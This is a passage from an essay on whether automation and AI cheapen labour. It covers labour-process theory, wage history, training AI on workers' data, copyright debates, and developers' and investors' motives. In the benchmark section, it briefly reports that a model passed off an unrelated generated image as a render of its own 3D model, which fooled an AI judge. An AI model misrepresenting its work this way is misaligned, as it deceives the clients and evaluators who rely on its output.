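- Employers do not always want to strip workers of discretion. The economist Andrew Friedman pointed out that many firms give skilled people "responsible autonomy", because workers who feel trusted do more and leave less often.
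- A craft can decay while the average job becomes more skilled, if new occupations appear. The sociologist Kenneth Spenner compared official ratings of American jobs over time in 1979 and found little change in average skill, with a slight rise if anything.

Braverman answered the third point by arguing that official labels are unreliable, because statisticians counted a machine operator with a few weeks' training as "semi-skilled" and a farmhand who had grown up with the work as unskilled. This is a fair criticism of the data, but it doesn't show that skill fell. His thesis also fits some periods much better than others. Machinery in the early textile mills created a great deal of routine work for people with little training, whereas Aurich and Dittmar note that automation has mostly removed routine work since about 1980.

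### Do employers aim machines at well-paid workers?

Employers can end up automating the jobs of workers who have won good terms even if they never think about control. Economists call the part of a wage above what the worker could earn elsewhere a *rent*. A worker may get a rent from a union, a licensing rule, or an employer who pays extra to keep staff loyal. Suppose one of two equally capable people earns $20 an hour in an ordinary job and the other earns $27 at a firm with a strong union. If a machine can do either job for $24 an hour, firms will automate the $27 job but not the $20 one.

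The second worker then moves to a $20 job. The firm saves $3 an hour, but the economy uses $24 of machinery to free a worker whose time is worth only $20 elsewhere. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025) build a model on this logic in *Automation and Rent Dissipation* and test it on American data from 1980 to 2016. On average, automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid about 35 per cent more than they could get elsewhere, much as in the example.

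Acemoglu and Restrepo found two signs that automation had reduced workers' rents, the pay they earn above what they could get elsewhere. Within groups more exposed to automation, the biggest relative losses fell between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where jobs with large rents would be expected, while the lowest-paid lost less. Exposed groups also shifted out of industries and occupations with signs of good jobs, such as low quit rates. Acemoglu and Restrepo conclude that automation accounts for 52 per cent of the rise in wage inequality between groups since 1980, and that lost rents make up about a fifth of this. They also estimate that savings from automation raised productivity by 3 per cent over the period, but that the loss of good jobs offset 60 to 90 per cent of the gain.

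This is perhaps the best modern evidence for the critics, because it suggests that a great deal of automation moved money from workers to firms without producing much. But most of the damage to wages came from an ordinary fall in demand for certain kinds of work, not from lost rents. The model also treats the size of each rent as fixed, so workers cannot save their jobs by accepting less. Under some kinds of bargaining they would accept less, and firms would have no reason to automate jobs just to avoid paying rents. Finally, firms in the model automate by comparing wages with the price of machines, not because they want to weaken workers.

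Inventors also respond to the price of labour. Hémous, Olsen and colleagues (2024), in *Induced Automation Innovation*, examined 3,236 firms that patented machinery between 1997 and 2011. Equipment makers sell abroad, so a wage change in one country affects each firm according to how much it sells there. When low-skilled wages rose by 1 per cent in a firm's markets, it filed 2 to 5 per cent more automation patents. Wages had no such effect on its patents for other machinery, such as energy-saving equipment. After Germany's Hartz reforms of 2003 to 2005 made low-skilled labour cheaper, foreign firms that relied more on German customers filed fewer automation patents.

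So the cost of labour strongly influences what people invent. But higher pay for skilled workers was associated with fewer automation patents, presumably because the machines of that time needed skilled people to run them. It is not yet known whether this pattern holds for machines that do skilled work themselves. According to a press release on AlphaGalileo, a research news service, the researchers have called for studies of how high-skill wages affect the development of AI.

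### What happened to pay

Brynjolfsson reports that median wages have risen tenfold since 1820. Even if employers have been using machines against workers for all that time, this rise is hard to reconcile with any claim that mechanisation mainly makes people poorer.

Wages took a long time to start rising. The economic historian Robert Allen estimated that British output per worker grew by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages (wages adjusted for prices) grew by about 12 per cent. He called this "Engels' pause", after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Over the following sixty years, output per worker grew by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent. Some historians think wages started rising earlier, but few dispute that they lagged well behind output per worker for several decades, long enough that someone who started work in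 1790 could easily have died before the gains arrived.

Allen's explanation resembles the race between automation and investment in Korinek and Suh's model. New technology raised the demand for capital, profits took a growing share of income, and wages caught up only after capital owners had reinvested enough of those profits. Others put more weight on unions, factory laws and the extension of the vote. These explanations are compatible, and they are hard to separate because the changes they cite happened at about the same time.

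Marx denied that the catching up was automatic. He imagined a carpet maker who employs 100 people at £30 a year and replaces half of them with machinery costing £1,500. The machinery uses up all the wages saved, leaving nothing to hire anyone else. If it cost only £1,000, the remaining £500 would employ sixteen people at most. The example leaves out buyers, who would have more to spend on other things if carpets became cheaper. Marx allows that machinery can increase employment in other industries, as the cotton mills did in coal mining. His better point is that a middle-aged carpet weaver was unlikely to become a miner, and the new jobs tended to go to younger people who had never learned the old trade.

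The history of Britain's hand-loom weavers supports his argument. Britain had around 240,000 cotton hand-loom weavers in about 1820 and fewer than 50,000 by the middle of the century. By then their pay was well under half its peak in the early 1800s. Most of that fall came before 1820, while power looms were still rare, and happened because weaving was easy to learn and too many people had taken it up. The power loom then kept their pay from recovering and took away most of the work. Meanwhile, Aurich and Dittmar found that after 1824 the pay of women and less skilled workers in textile factories, who were among those with the least power there, rose relative to that of skilled men.

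New kinds of work eventually absorbed far more people than the machines had displaced. David Autor and colleagues estimated that about 60 per cent of Americans employed in 2018 worked in job titles that did not exist in 1940. Between 1940 and 1980, much of the new work was in factories and offices at middling pay. Since then it has mostly been either well-paid professional work or badly paid services, which helps explain why some people have gained so little. Axios' *How automation led to stagnant wages and inequality* (2021) reports that American men without a high-school degree were still earning 15 per cent less, after inflation, than such men had earned in 1980.

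In the past, people moved into new work because there was always something valuable that machines couldn't do. That history is reassuring about machines that emulate human intelligence only if there is still valuable work they can't do.

### Motive and outcome

The critics are right about motive in particular cases. Mill owners commissioned a machine to defeat a strike, managers liked the idea of taking decisions away from machinists, and inventors put more effort into replacing workers when those workers cost more. But these cases do not show that machinery in general is meant to weaken workers. In Hémous and colleagues' data, machinery of every sort makes up about 18 per cent of all patents, and automation is only part of that. The count leaves out much software, so the true share of labour-saving inventions is probably higher, but most inventions seem to have some other purpose.

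Average pay rose enormously after a long delay, but some trades never recovered. A builder's motive is a poor guide to how the workers affected by a machine fared. By his own account, Edmund Cartwright, a clergyman, designed an early power loom in 1785 after hearing some men from Manchester say that there would soon be more cotton yarn than hands to weave it. He was not trying to break a strike, but his loom, once others had made it practical, helped to ruin the hand-loom weavers. Roberts built his mule to curb the spinners' power, yet two generations later their successors were among the best-paid workers in the mills.

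## Does AI take its skill from the workers it competes with?

Richard Roberts had to invent a mechanism that could do a spinner's job. The engineers behind record-playback took a simpler approach and built a machine tool that copied a machinist's movements. Modern AI is closer to record-playback. It learns mostly from what people have written, drawn and done, although it learns from millions of people at once and seldom reproduces any one person's work exactly.

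### Where a model's skill comes from

Older software needed a programmer who could spell out every step, so it could not take over skills that people have but cannot explain. A language model can learn such skills from examples. Developers first train it to predict each next word in an enormous collection of text, using software that adjusts the model to make its predictions slightly better. If a page gives a sentence in Czech and then in English, knowing some Czech makes the English much easier to predict. The model therefore learns from thousands of translators who published their work for other reasons. Image generators learn in a similar way from pictures with captions.

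At this stage the model writes fluently but follows instructions badly, so developers pay people to write good answers and to judge which answers are best. A second model learns to predict those judgements, and the developers then train the language model to give answers that the second model rates highly. When OpenAI described this method in 2022, it had hired about forty contractors for this work. Pay depends on how hard the people are to replace. *Time* magazine reported in 2023 that workers in Kenya had earned less than $2 an hour labelling violent and abusive text for OpenAI. Two years later, Bloomberg reported that the company was paying former investment bankers $150 an hour to build the kind of financial models that junior bankers build.

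*Vectors for Workers* (Pasquinelli, 2025) traces this trade back to Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for tiny online tasks. Its workers did much of the labelling for ImageNet, the collection of pictures researchers used to train the first really successful image-recognition systems.

Published text mostly shows finished work. A company report doesn't show which files its writer opened or how she fixed a broken spreadsheet. Developers of *agents*, AI programs that carry out whole tasks on a computer, therefore also look for records of people as they work.

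Some of a model's skill comes from practice. In mathematics and programming, a computer can check many answers automatically, so a model can try thousands of solutions while its developers reinforce the ones that work. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that this kind of practice made a model much better at reasoning without any worked examples from people, although people had written the text it was first trained on. The more a model learns by practice, the harder it is to say that it took its skill from workers, even if it threatens their jobs just as much.

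### The brain or the workplace?

Pasquinelli makes the broadest claim about what AI takes from labour. In *The Eye of the Master*, he argues that AI imitates the organisation of work rather than the brain. He bases this on what he calls the labour theory of automation. When people divide a job into simple steps, the division shows which steps a machine could do, and inventors copy it, as Babbage did with de Prony's human calculators. The division of labour has since spread beyond the factory into the rest of social life, and machine learning can find the patterns it leaves in data. A large model can therefore imitate what Pasquinelli calls "labour and collective behaviours at large".

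Reviewers doubt that Pasquinelli's book *The Eye of the Master* proves that relations between employers and workers drove the design of AI. Kohlbry (2024), in *Marc Kohlbry reviews The Eye of the Master*, objects that the book never shows concretely how this happened. He adds that Pasquinelli himself accepts that AI takes its form from artificial neural networks, which are webs of simple units loosely based on nerve cells. Sergio Gamonal, a labour lawyer who reviewed the book for the *International Labour Review* in 2026, thinks that efforts to build better weapons mattered as much as the division of labour.

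In *Beyond the Schism of Value Form and Labor Form in AI Studies*, Pasquinelli (2024) answered Kohlbry that the book is a history of how work and technical ideas shaped each other, and was never meant as a study of particular workplaces. He attributed much of the disagreement to a dispute among Marxists over whether to start from value and money or from the organisation of labour. This explains why the book contains no workplace studies, but it doesn't answer Kohlbry's main objection. He also warned that a likeness between two structures can reasonably suggest a hypothesis but is a poor basis for a thesis. Yet in his 2025 lecture he asserts a "structural isomorphism", or sameness of form, between labour, automation and commodities, and offers little evidence beyond the likeness. In a footnote to the lecture, he grants that the army played a role in the development of technology, but adds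 that some scholars think war has only sped up technologies that already existed.

Pasquinelli's most interesting evidence is the perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt developed in the 1950s. According to Pasquinelli, Rosenblatt took the mathematics from psychometrics, the statistics of mental testing. That weakens the idea that he simply copied the brain. But a mental test isn't a workplace, and Pasquinelli can connect the two only by pointing out that such tests help to sort workers into grades. The methods behind language models also work on protein sequences, which no workforce organised.

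The labour theory is much more convincing about what models learn from than about how engineers design them. Training text is full of people working together by answering questions, correcting drafts and translating for one another. The critics' claim that AI captures human labour depends only on the part of the theory about what models learn from.

### What the best support agents taught a machine

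The clearest evidence that a worker's skill can pass into a machine comes from an American company that sells software to small businesses. Its support agents, most of them in the Philippines, answer technical questions by chat. An AI firm trained a language model on past chats, labelled with results such as how long each took and whether the agent solved the problem. The firm gave extra weight to chats by top performers, who know when to ask another question before suggesting a solution and how to calm an angry customer. That knowledge is hard to turn into rules. The tool suggests replies, and the agent decides whether to use them.

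*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024) studied 3 million chats by 5,172 customer-support agents. Their company introduced the AI tool gradually, mostly in late 2020 and early 2021. Trainers could take only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got it in different months. The study could therefore compare agents who had the tool with colleagues who did not have it yet.

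Agents with the tool solved 15 per cent more problems an hour. The least skilled fifth solved 36 per cent more, while the most skilled fifth showed no significant gain on this measure. The most skilled agents handled slightly more chats an hour but solved a slightly smaller share of their customers' problems. Agents with the tool did as well after two months in the job as agents without it did after more than six.

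This looks like the best agents' know-how spreading to everyone else. Brynjolfsson and colleagues described it that way in the first version of the paper, released in 2023, but called the evidence suggestive. Weaker agents also began to write more like strong ones. The similarity between the two groups' writing rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means that two texts have the same meaning, although a change in what customers asked about could explain some of the rise.

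Agents who had used the tool for a few months also kept working faster when it broke down. They had evidently learned something, which complicates the charge that AI captures workers' skill. The company now owns software that contains some of what its experts knew, but many beginners now know it too. Newer agents with the tool were also less likely to quit.

The experts have more reason to complain. Suppose an expert solves three problems an hour and a beginner solves 1.5. With the tool, the beginner solves 36 per cent more, or about two. The expert used to be worth two beginners and is now worth about one and a half, partly because of her own chats.

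Brynjolfsson and colleagues had no data on pay. Managers told them that bonuses made up 20 to 40 per cent of a typical agent's earnings and that some agents had probably earned more because of the tool. The managers also said that companies commonly raise targets when too many people reach them. If that happened here, an expert who solved no more problems than before could have lost her bonus because her colleagues had learned from her. The company could also have handled the same number of problems with about 12 per cent fewer hours of work, though better service might lead customers to ask for help more often.

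Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that a support agent now produces both help for the customer and training data for the next version of the tool, and suggest that companies may have to reward agents for the data. This would be in the companies' own interest, because if the top agents stop finding solutions of their own, the tool will have less to learn from. Those agents gradually accepted more of the tool's suggestions, even though this slightly lowered the quality of their work. *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top performers work.

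### Recording people at their desks

The support agents' chats existed before anyone thought of training a model on them, but in April 2026 Meta began to collect data from its staff specifically for training. Ars Technica's *Meta will train AI agents by tracking employees' mouse, keyboard use* (2026) describes software that recorded the mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes of American employees and took occasional screenshots. A memo told employees that they could improve the company's models "simply by doing their daily work". According to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, expected agents to "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

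Meta employees could not opt out of the programme at first. Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026) reports that more than 1,800 of them signed a petition against it. Most objections concerned privacy, since the software might pick up passwords, immigration documents or card details, but some employees feared that they were helping to train their replacements. In June Meta let them pause the recording for up to thirty minutes at a time. Later that month it suspended the programme because an engineer had discovered that people across the company could see the data, including private conversations. Meta said it would make participation optional if it restarted the programme. It has not said whether it trained any model on the data.

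Meta's models were already good at programming, and the company wanted to record how people choose from menus and use keyboard shortcuts so that the models could learn to do the same. Nobody earns a higher salary for knowing how to use a menu. But an agent that can write a program and still can't use an office computer well needs a person's help, so a common skill may be the last thing keeping a highly paid one in demand. A recording can therefore be worth far more to an employer than the market value of the skill it captures.

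LeadDev's *Meta is watching workers' clicks and keystrokes to train AI* (2026) reports Meta's answer that agents meant to help people with everyday tasks need real examples of how people use computers. That is true, but a company could pay volunteers for such examples, much as OpenAI paid bankers.

### Is training a kind of theft?

A translator whose work has helped to train a model can still translate, so training hasn't taken the skill away as theft takes away property. Copyright forbids some copying even when the owner keeps the original, but it protects particular works, not a style, a method or a skill.

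Two American judges have disagreed about whether training AI on books is like teaching people to write. In June 2025 William Alsup, ruling on Anthropic's use of books for training, said the authors' complaint was like objecting that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competitors. Two days later, in a similar case against Meta, Vince Chhabria rejected the comparison, since one person with a model can produce countless competing works in very little time. He still ruled for Meta, because the authors had not shown that such competition had harmed their sales. Even on his view, authors could bring a copyright claim only over the copying of their books, since copyright does not protect skill.

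Bozenhard (2026), in *Inspirational Responsibility, Intellectual Property, and AI Training*, takes up the moral version of the problem. Training can be theft only if it violates a property right, and any right that let creators forbid it seems likely to forbid human learning as well, because artists constantly learn from and imitate one another. The philosopher James McIntyre has offered two ways round this:

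- Creators might have a strong right over their work, similar to a patent. People could still learn from the work because their freedom of thought outweighs that right, while a machine has no such freedom. McIntyre himself doubts that creators have so strong a right.
- The owner of a website might forbid programs that copy its contents, just as a gallery may forbid photography.

Bozenhard objects that the gallery argument protects the site's owner, who often isn't the creator. An illustrator who shows her work on Instagram has little influence over Meta, which trains its own models on public posts going back to 2007. In many countries she has no practical way to refuse except by giving up her audience.

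Bozenhard's own proposal rests on what he calls inspirational responsibility. People can praise James Joyce for what he did with Homer, blame a plagiarist, and ask either of them for reasons. Nobody can do that with a model, so Bozenhard argues that there is a morally relevant difference between a person who learns from a work and a machine that does. He admits that he has not yet turned this into a definite property right.

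The difference is real, but it isn't enough to support Bozenhard's argument. A search engine can't give reasons for how it uses the pages it indexes, and few writers think that it wrongs them. The people who chose the training data can also be held responsible. Bozenhard replies that responsibility may then be spread over too many people, but this seems a weak answer when a single company made the decision.

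Others think about labour instead of property. Miller reports in *New Research Challenges Tech Giants to Recognize Users as Laborers, Not Byproducts* that the business ethicist Tae Wan Kim and Nicholas Vincent of Simon Fraser University argue that technology companies treat people's data like horse manure, a by-product that anyone may pick up. They count clicking and scrolling as a "thin form of labor". This fits a reCAPTCHA well, since a person who identifies the traffic lights in a picture is doing a small job for somebody else. It is much less convincing for someone who is just reading the news, and companies can reply that their users get free services in return. Kim and Vincent answer that users have no say in those terms. They recommend data unions and data strikes, in which users withhold their data together.

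In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) use "expertise theft" to mean both the collection of published work without payment and the growing practice of training models on a company's own experts. Few employees, they write, would willingly train an apprentice designed to replace them. They reject the assumption, which they think is common in the AI industry, that creators are owed nothing when machines learn from their work and then compete with them, but they do not claim that all training is theft.

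Their account of expertise also shows how copying a skill can lower the pay of someone who still has it. Expertise commands high pay only if it is both necessary and scarce. American air traffic controllers typically earn about $145,000 a year and school crossing guards about $40,000. Both keep people safe, but almost anyone can learn to be a crossing guard in a few days. If a machine made air traffic control equally easy to supply, controllers would know as much as before and earn much less. Still, it is odd to call this theft, because nobody owns the scarcity of a skill. Opening a new training college for controllers would also make them less scarce, but that would not be theft.

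### Consent, payment and being undersold

The charge of theft combines three separate complaints: people did not agree to the training, they were not paid for it, and AI trained on their work now undersells them.

Of these complaints, being undersold is the most painful, but it is the weakest objection to training. If a developer had left one translator's work out of its data, her rates would have fallen just as far, because the model would have learned from other translators. If it had learned entirely by practice, without using any translator's work, they would all still be undersold. People have also long accepted that a pupil may compete with the teacher. Unlike a pupil, a model can serve every client at once, and apprentices traditionally gave the master years of low-paid work in exchange for their training. These differences make the damage larger and the exchange less fair, but they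 would matter equally if the machine had learned from somebody else. Anyone who objects to the damage therefore has to object to the machine itself, whatever it learned from.

The complaint about consent depends on where the material came from. People who publish invite others to learn from their work, and they have never been able to choose who does. Some published long before anyone could have imagined a language model, which deserves some weight, but writers have never been able to veto new uses of what readers learn from them. Private conversations, chats with customers and keystrokes are different because nobody published them, so Meta's employees had a sound objection even if no model learned from them.

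Asking each worker for permission may not help much, though. A company with 100 support agents might want to train a tool on the chats of any twenty. The tool will cost every agent $2,000 in future pay, and the company offers $500 to each one who agrees. Each agent knows the tool will arrive whether or not she signs, so she is better off taking the money. All 100 sign, and each ends up $1,500 worse off. If they bargained together, they could refuse or ask for more than $2,000 each. Kim and Vincent are therefore right to emphasise collective action, whether or not clicks should be called labour. The example also suggests that the bankers' voluntary, well-paid agreement with OpenAI doesn't settle whether the arrangement is fair to other bankers.

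It is fair for people to demand payment when AI is trained on their work, but most would get very little. Language models read text in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and a large model may train on 15 trillion of them. A novelist with ten books has written perhaps 1.3 million. If the developer shared out $1 billion a year in proportion to the text, she would get about $90, which could not replace a lost income. The models could not be built without people's writing, but each person's contribution is worth almost nothing, so the payment looks more like something the industry owes the public than a debt to each writer.

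The best support agents are in a much stronger position. The company knew who they were and gave extra weight to their chats. Colleagues who learned from those chats became more productive, and the company could have measured by how much. The chats were unpublished, and people don't ordinarily learn from one another by having an employer copy their conversations into a product. The agents' wages were set for helping customers, when nobody expected the chats to train a machine. An employer may say those wages covered everything the agents typed, but the company still got something valuable that it had never bargained for.

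## Is cheaper labour what AI developers and employers are after?

The motive of the mill owners who approached Richard Roberts in the 1820s is easy to establish because they told him what they wanted. It is harder to say whether AI development as a whole serves *mainly* to cheapen labour, because its thousands of developers, investors and customers want different things.

One way to test whether AI is mainly a means of cheapening labour is to imagine that it worked as well as it does now but saved nobody any wages, perhaps because the law made employers keep all their staff at full pay. If most developers would then lose interest, cheaper labour is their main aim. If most of the funding would go elsewhere, cheaper labour is the main reason for it, and if most customers would cancel, saving wages is AI's main use. Nobody can run this experiment, but people's statements, spending and behaviour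 give some idea of how it would turn out.

### What developers say they want

The researchers who gave AI its name wanted to study intelligence, not save on labour. In 1955 John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon asked the Rockefeller Foundation to fund a summer of research at Dartmouth College. They wanted to work on the conjecture that a machine could in principle simulate every feature of intelligence, and to find out how machines could use language, form concepts and solve "kinds of problems now reserved for humans". Their reasons were scientific, even though Rochester designed computers at IBM and so knew what business customers paid for.

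In 2005 Nils Nilsson, who had worked on one of the first robots able to plan its own actions, suggested replacing the Turing test with an "employment test", in which researchers would measure progress by the fraction of ordinary jobs that machines could do acceptably. He wanted machines to take over work without making people poorer, not to help employers cut pay. In 1984 he had argued that AI would greatly reduce the need for human toil and that most people would rather do something other than their present jobs. He thought the difficulty was how they would get an income without those jobs.

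OpenAI's definition of AGI also uses paid work as its measure, though other definitions are possible. *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* (Mollick, 2026) takes AGI to mean an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that one can do with a computer, and notes that this excludes most actual jobs. But the choice of measure is weak evidence of motive. A researcher with no interest in business might still choose paid work, because customers have already decided what it is worth.

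Private contracts are better evidence of what developers want. In December 2024 *The Information*, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft had agreed a year earlier to count AGI as achieved only when OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profit. Both companies clearly cared about profit, but that doesn't mean they were after cheaper labour, because they could also profit from customers who don't employ anyone.

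The developer that best fits the critics' picture is Mechanize, a start-up founded in 2025 by three former researchers at the institute Epoch AI. It builds simulated workplaces where AI agents can practise, and says it aims for the full automation of all work. Its founders described their market as everything workers earn, which they put at about $18 trillion a year in the United States and $60 trillion worldwide. One founder, Tamay Besiroglu, told TechCrunch that people might be better off even if wages fell, because they also get income from rents, dividends and welfare. That argument offers little to people who own nothing, and the richest tenth of American households hold close to nine-tenths of all shares.

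Other developers have aims that have little to do with wages. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has long described the plan as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else. The company gave away its predictions of the shapes of some 200 million proteins, which would be an odd choice if the tool were meant to cut payrolls. So cheap labour is the stated aim of some developers, but it can't be the main aim of the field.

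### Developers who warn about jobs

The heads of the two best-known AI companies have said they expect their products to make labour cheaper. In his 2021 essay *Moore's Law for Everything*, Sam Altman predicted that the price of many kinds of labour would fall towards zero once AI joined the workforce. He thought most people would end up worse off than they were unless governments changed their policies. He proposed an annual tax of 2.5 per cent on the market value of large companies, payable in shares, and on the value of privately held land, with the proceeds shared among all adult citizens.

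In May 2025 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told Axios that AI could eliminate half of entry-level office jobs within one to five years and push unemployment to between 10 and 20 per cent. He suggested, among other remedies, a "token tax" that would send perhaps 3 per cent of the revenue from each use of a model to the government for redistribution.

Blix and Glimmer are suspicious of alarming predictions from people with something to sell. They mostly mean warnings of human extinction, which they compare to a sales pitch, since anything that could destroy humanity must be very powerful. The same suspicion fits warnings about jobs even better, because employers who hear that a program may eliminate half of all junior office jobs also learn that it might cut their payroll.

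Altman's and Amodei's warnings about cheaper labour are probably sincere, since sellers don't normally ask the government to tax their own product. Altman had no chatbot to sell in 2021, and he had already begun to raise money for an experiment that gave 1,000 Americans $1,000 a month for three years. The warnings show that both men foresee cheaper labour and have decided to go ahead, which is different from wanting it. If a government passed the taxes they propose, they would presumably carry on building AI.

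But neither has made his company's work conditional on such a tax. For an office worker who loses their job in the meantime, it makes no practical difference whether Amodei wanted that or only expected it.

### Grading machines on paid work

Developers also reveal their aims by what they measure. The test closest to Nilsson's proposal is the Remote Labor Index, created by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that warns about the dangers of AI, and Scale AI, a company that supplies data to AI developers. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed, such as architectural drawings, animations, video games and data analysis. The projects had taken more than 6,000 hours and were worth about $144,000. Most of them came from freelancers on Upwork, who received an average of $41 for a sample of past work. Half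 of the projects had originally cost $200 or more.

An AI agent gets the client's instructions and files and produces its own version of the work. Three people compare it with the freelancer's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least equally good. The *automation rate* is the percentage of projects on which at least two of them say yes.

When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 per cent and would have earned $1,720. Agents delivered corrupt files, changed the look of a house from one drawing to the next, and in one case made an eight-second video instead of an eight-minute one. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8 per cent in the summer of 2026. In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported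 41.3 per cent for the newest version.

The index also measures *autoflation*, the percentage fall in the total cost of a bundle of projects if clients always choose the cheapest acceptable version. For example, a designer might charge $200 for a logo and $600 for an animation. If an agent can make the logo for $20 but fails at the animation, the total cost drops from $800 to $620, an autoflation of 22.5 per cent. This is close to what critics mean by cheapening, although it measures what clients could pay rather than what freelancers receive.

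The formula leaves out failed attempts, which can be expensive. The Center for AI Safety allowed Fable 5 up to $150 per project. A client who spent that much on every project and could use 15.8 per cent of the results would pay about $950 for each usable one, compared with an average of about $630 for a freelancer. If 41.3 per cent were usable, each would cost about $360. These figures are upper bounds, because many attempts cost less than the limit. Even so, they suggest that agents became a serious alternative to freelancers only during 2026.

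For now, a person also has to check the work. When the Center for AI Safety tried using an AI judge, the judge passed 17.9 per cent of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whereas human graders passed 6.3 per cent. In one project, GPT-5.5 had submitted an attractive picture from an image generator instead of a view of its own crude 3D model. A judge could catch this only by opening the 3D model in the right program, which AI agents are still bad at.

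A freelance project is also simpler than a job, and the index excludes work that involves talking to the client or working in a team. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on the institute's own regular work, such as planning research and designing graphics, and the best model scored 65 per cent on average. In a later round, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models, including the newest from Anthropic and OpenAI, met the standard expected of an employee.

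The index seems to be weak evidence about the motives of developers or employers. Mazeika and colleagues think that AI differs from earlier machines because developers are explicitly trying to automate human intelligence itself. An AI that could do all of today's remote work could probably also do whatever new work displaced people moved into. This suggests that the effects could reach far, but the index is meant to help the public follow automation and prepare for it.

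Companies' use of such scores is better evidence of what they are after. Anthropic published its result when it launched the model, and Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks* rank models on "economically valuable tasks" in law, accounting and banking, so both companies think customers want to know how much paid work a model can do. Yet Anthropic opened its announcement with other achievements, including two solved problems in black hole physics and software migrations that its engineers would otherwise have found infeasible, and nobody loses wages when a model does work that nobody would have done without it.

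### Does the money have to come out of wages?

Critics argue that technology companies are investing so much in AI that only the money employers pay their workers is large enough to provide the return they need. According to *Fortune* in October 2026, Amazon planned to spend about $220 billion on equipment and buildings that year, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion. That is up to $740 billion in total, most of it for data centres.

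Some investors see paid labour as the market for AI. In 2024 two partners at Sequoia Capital, a venture capital firm that has invested in OpenAI, wrote that AI companies could turn labour into software, making their market the trillions of dollars firms spend on services rather than the money they spend on software. Foundation Capital, another venture capital firm, estimated the opportunity at $4.6 trillion a year, counting salaries as well as outsourced services. These statements are better evidence than a mission statement because the investors were telling founders and colleagues where they expected the profit to come from.

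The arithmetic is less decisive. Suppose the four companies replace their equipment every five years and want a return of 10 per cent a year. The spending of 2026 then has to bring in about $195 billion a year for five years, after the cost of electricity and staff. If they go on spending at that rate, they will soon have five years' worth of equipment in use and will need close to $1 trillion a year. Here are some places from which it might come:

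| Source | Rough yearly amount |
|---|---|
| A billion people paying $20 a month | $240 billion |
| All the world's advertising | $1 trillion |
| 2 per cent of the world's pay, on Mechanize's estimate | $1.2 trillion |

Wages are by far the largest source of money that could repay the investment in AI, and a small share of them would be enough. Subscriptions alone would not suffice, and AI cannot capture the whole advertising market. The consultancy Bain & Company calculated in 2025 that the industry would need about $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030. Bain expected it to fall $800 billion short even if firms moved all their in-house computing budgets to the cloud and reinvested all their savings from using AI in areas such as customer support and research. By that estimate, cutting costs would not repay the investment either, and AI would have to help create something new.

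The argument fails because of the word "only". An employer can pay for AI out of extra output without paying anybody less. Suppose a programmer earns $200,000 and a coding assistant that costs $10,000 a year lets her produce 20 per cent more. If her work was worth at least her salary, the extra output is worth at least $40,000, so the employer gains at least $30,000 while her pay stays the same. In the wage bargain between the translator and the agency, a tool that still required her work even raised her pay. Much of firms' AI spending so far has been on coding assistants of this kind.

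The choice of fields is weak evidence for the same conclusion. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) write that many tasks already don't justify the price of Fable 5.2, so they test models in fields where they expect the best ones to matter most, such as chip design, biology and materials science. They deliberately leave out large parts of the economy, such as government and real estate, which is where an investor who only wanted to replace as many workers as possible would look. But they also include law and finance, where high salaries make the saving on each replaced worker large.

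Scientific discovery is the main rival explanation for the spending, since a new drug or battery could repay the cost of a great deal of computing without replacing any workers. In 2025, while they were still at Epoch AI, two of Mechanize's founders, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, argued that most of AI's value would instead come from automating ordinary work throughout the economy, because research is a small part of it. The United States spends about 3.5 per cent of its output on research and development, and more than half on wages and benefits. Erdil and Barnett may underestimate what a few great inventions would be worth, but their reasoning shows why investors find automating labour so attractive.

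If AI saved no wages, much of the money invested in it would probably go elsewhere. It is uncertain whether most of the money would, because Meta, for example, would still buy computers to choose which advertisements to show. Cheaper labour is therefore the largest single thing investors are betting on, which supports a weaker version of the critics' claim.

### What employers say

Employers give several reasons for adopting AI, and saving labour is rarely the only one. In a US Census Bureau survey of more than 300,000 firms, covering 2016 to 2018, the most common reason for using AI was to make processes better or more reliable, though many of the firms using it also wanted to automate tasks that people had done. In a survey from early 2024, about a quarter of the firms that used AI had given it tasks their employees used to do, but few had cut jobs as a result.

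Employers put more weight on cost in more recent surveys. In McKinsey's global survey of 2025, 80 per cent of respondents said that efficiency was one of their company's aims for AI. The companies that benefited most from AI usually aimed for growth or innovation too. About a third of respondents expected AI to shrink their workforce in the following year, 43 per cent expected no change and 13 per cent expected growth. The World Economic Forum surveyed more than 1,000 large employers for its *Future of Jobs Report 2025*. Some 40 per cent planned to reduce staff where AI could do the tasks, half planned to reorient their business around AI, and 77 per cent planned to retrain people.

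Managers have reasons to distort their answers, since admitting to planned job cuts upsets staff and boasting of them may please shareholders. It therefore helps to look at what they write to their own employees. In April 2025 Tobi Lütke, the head of the e-commerce company Shopify, told teams that before asking for more people they had to show why AI could not do the work. Two months later Andy Jassy, the head of Amazon, told employees that he expected AI to reduce the number of office staff over the next few years. Most of Jassy's message, however, was about new products, including a better voice assistant and tools for shoppers and sellers.

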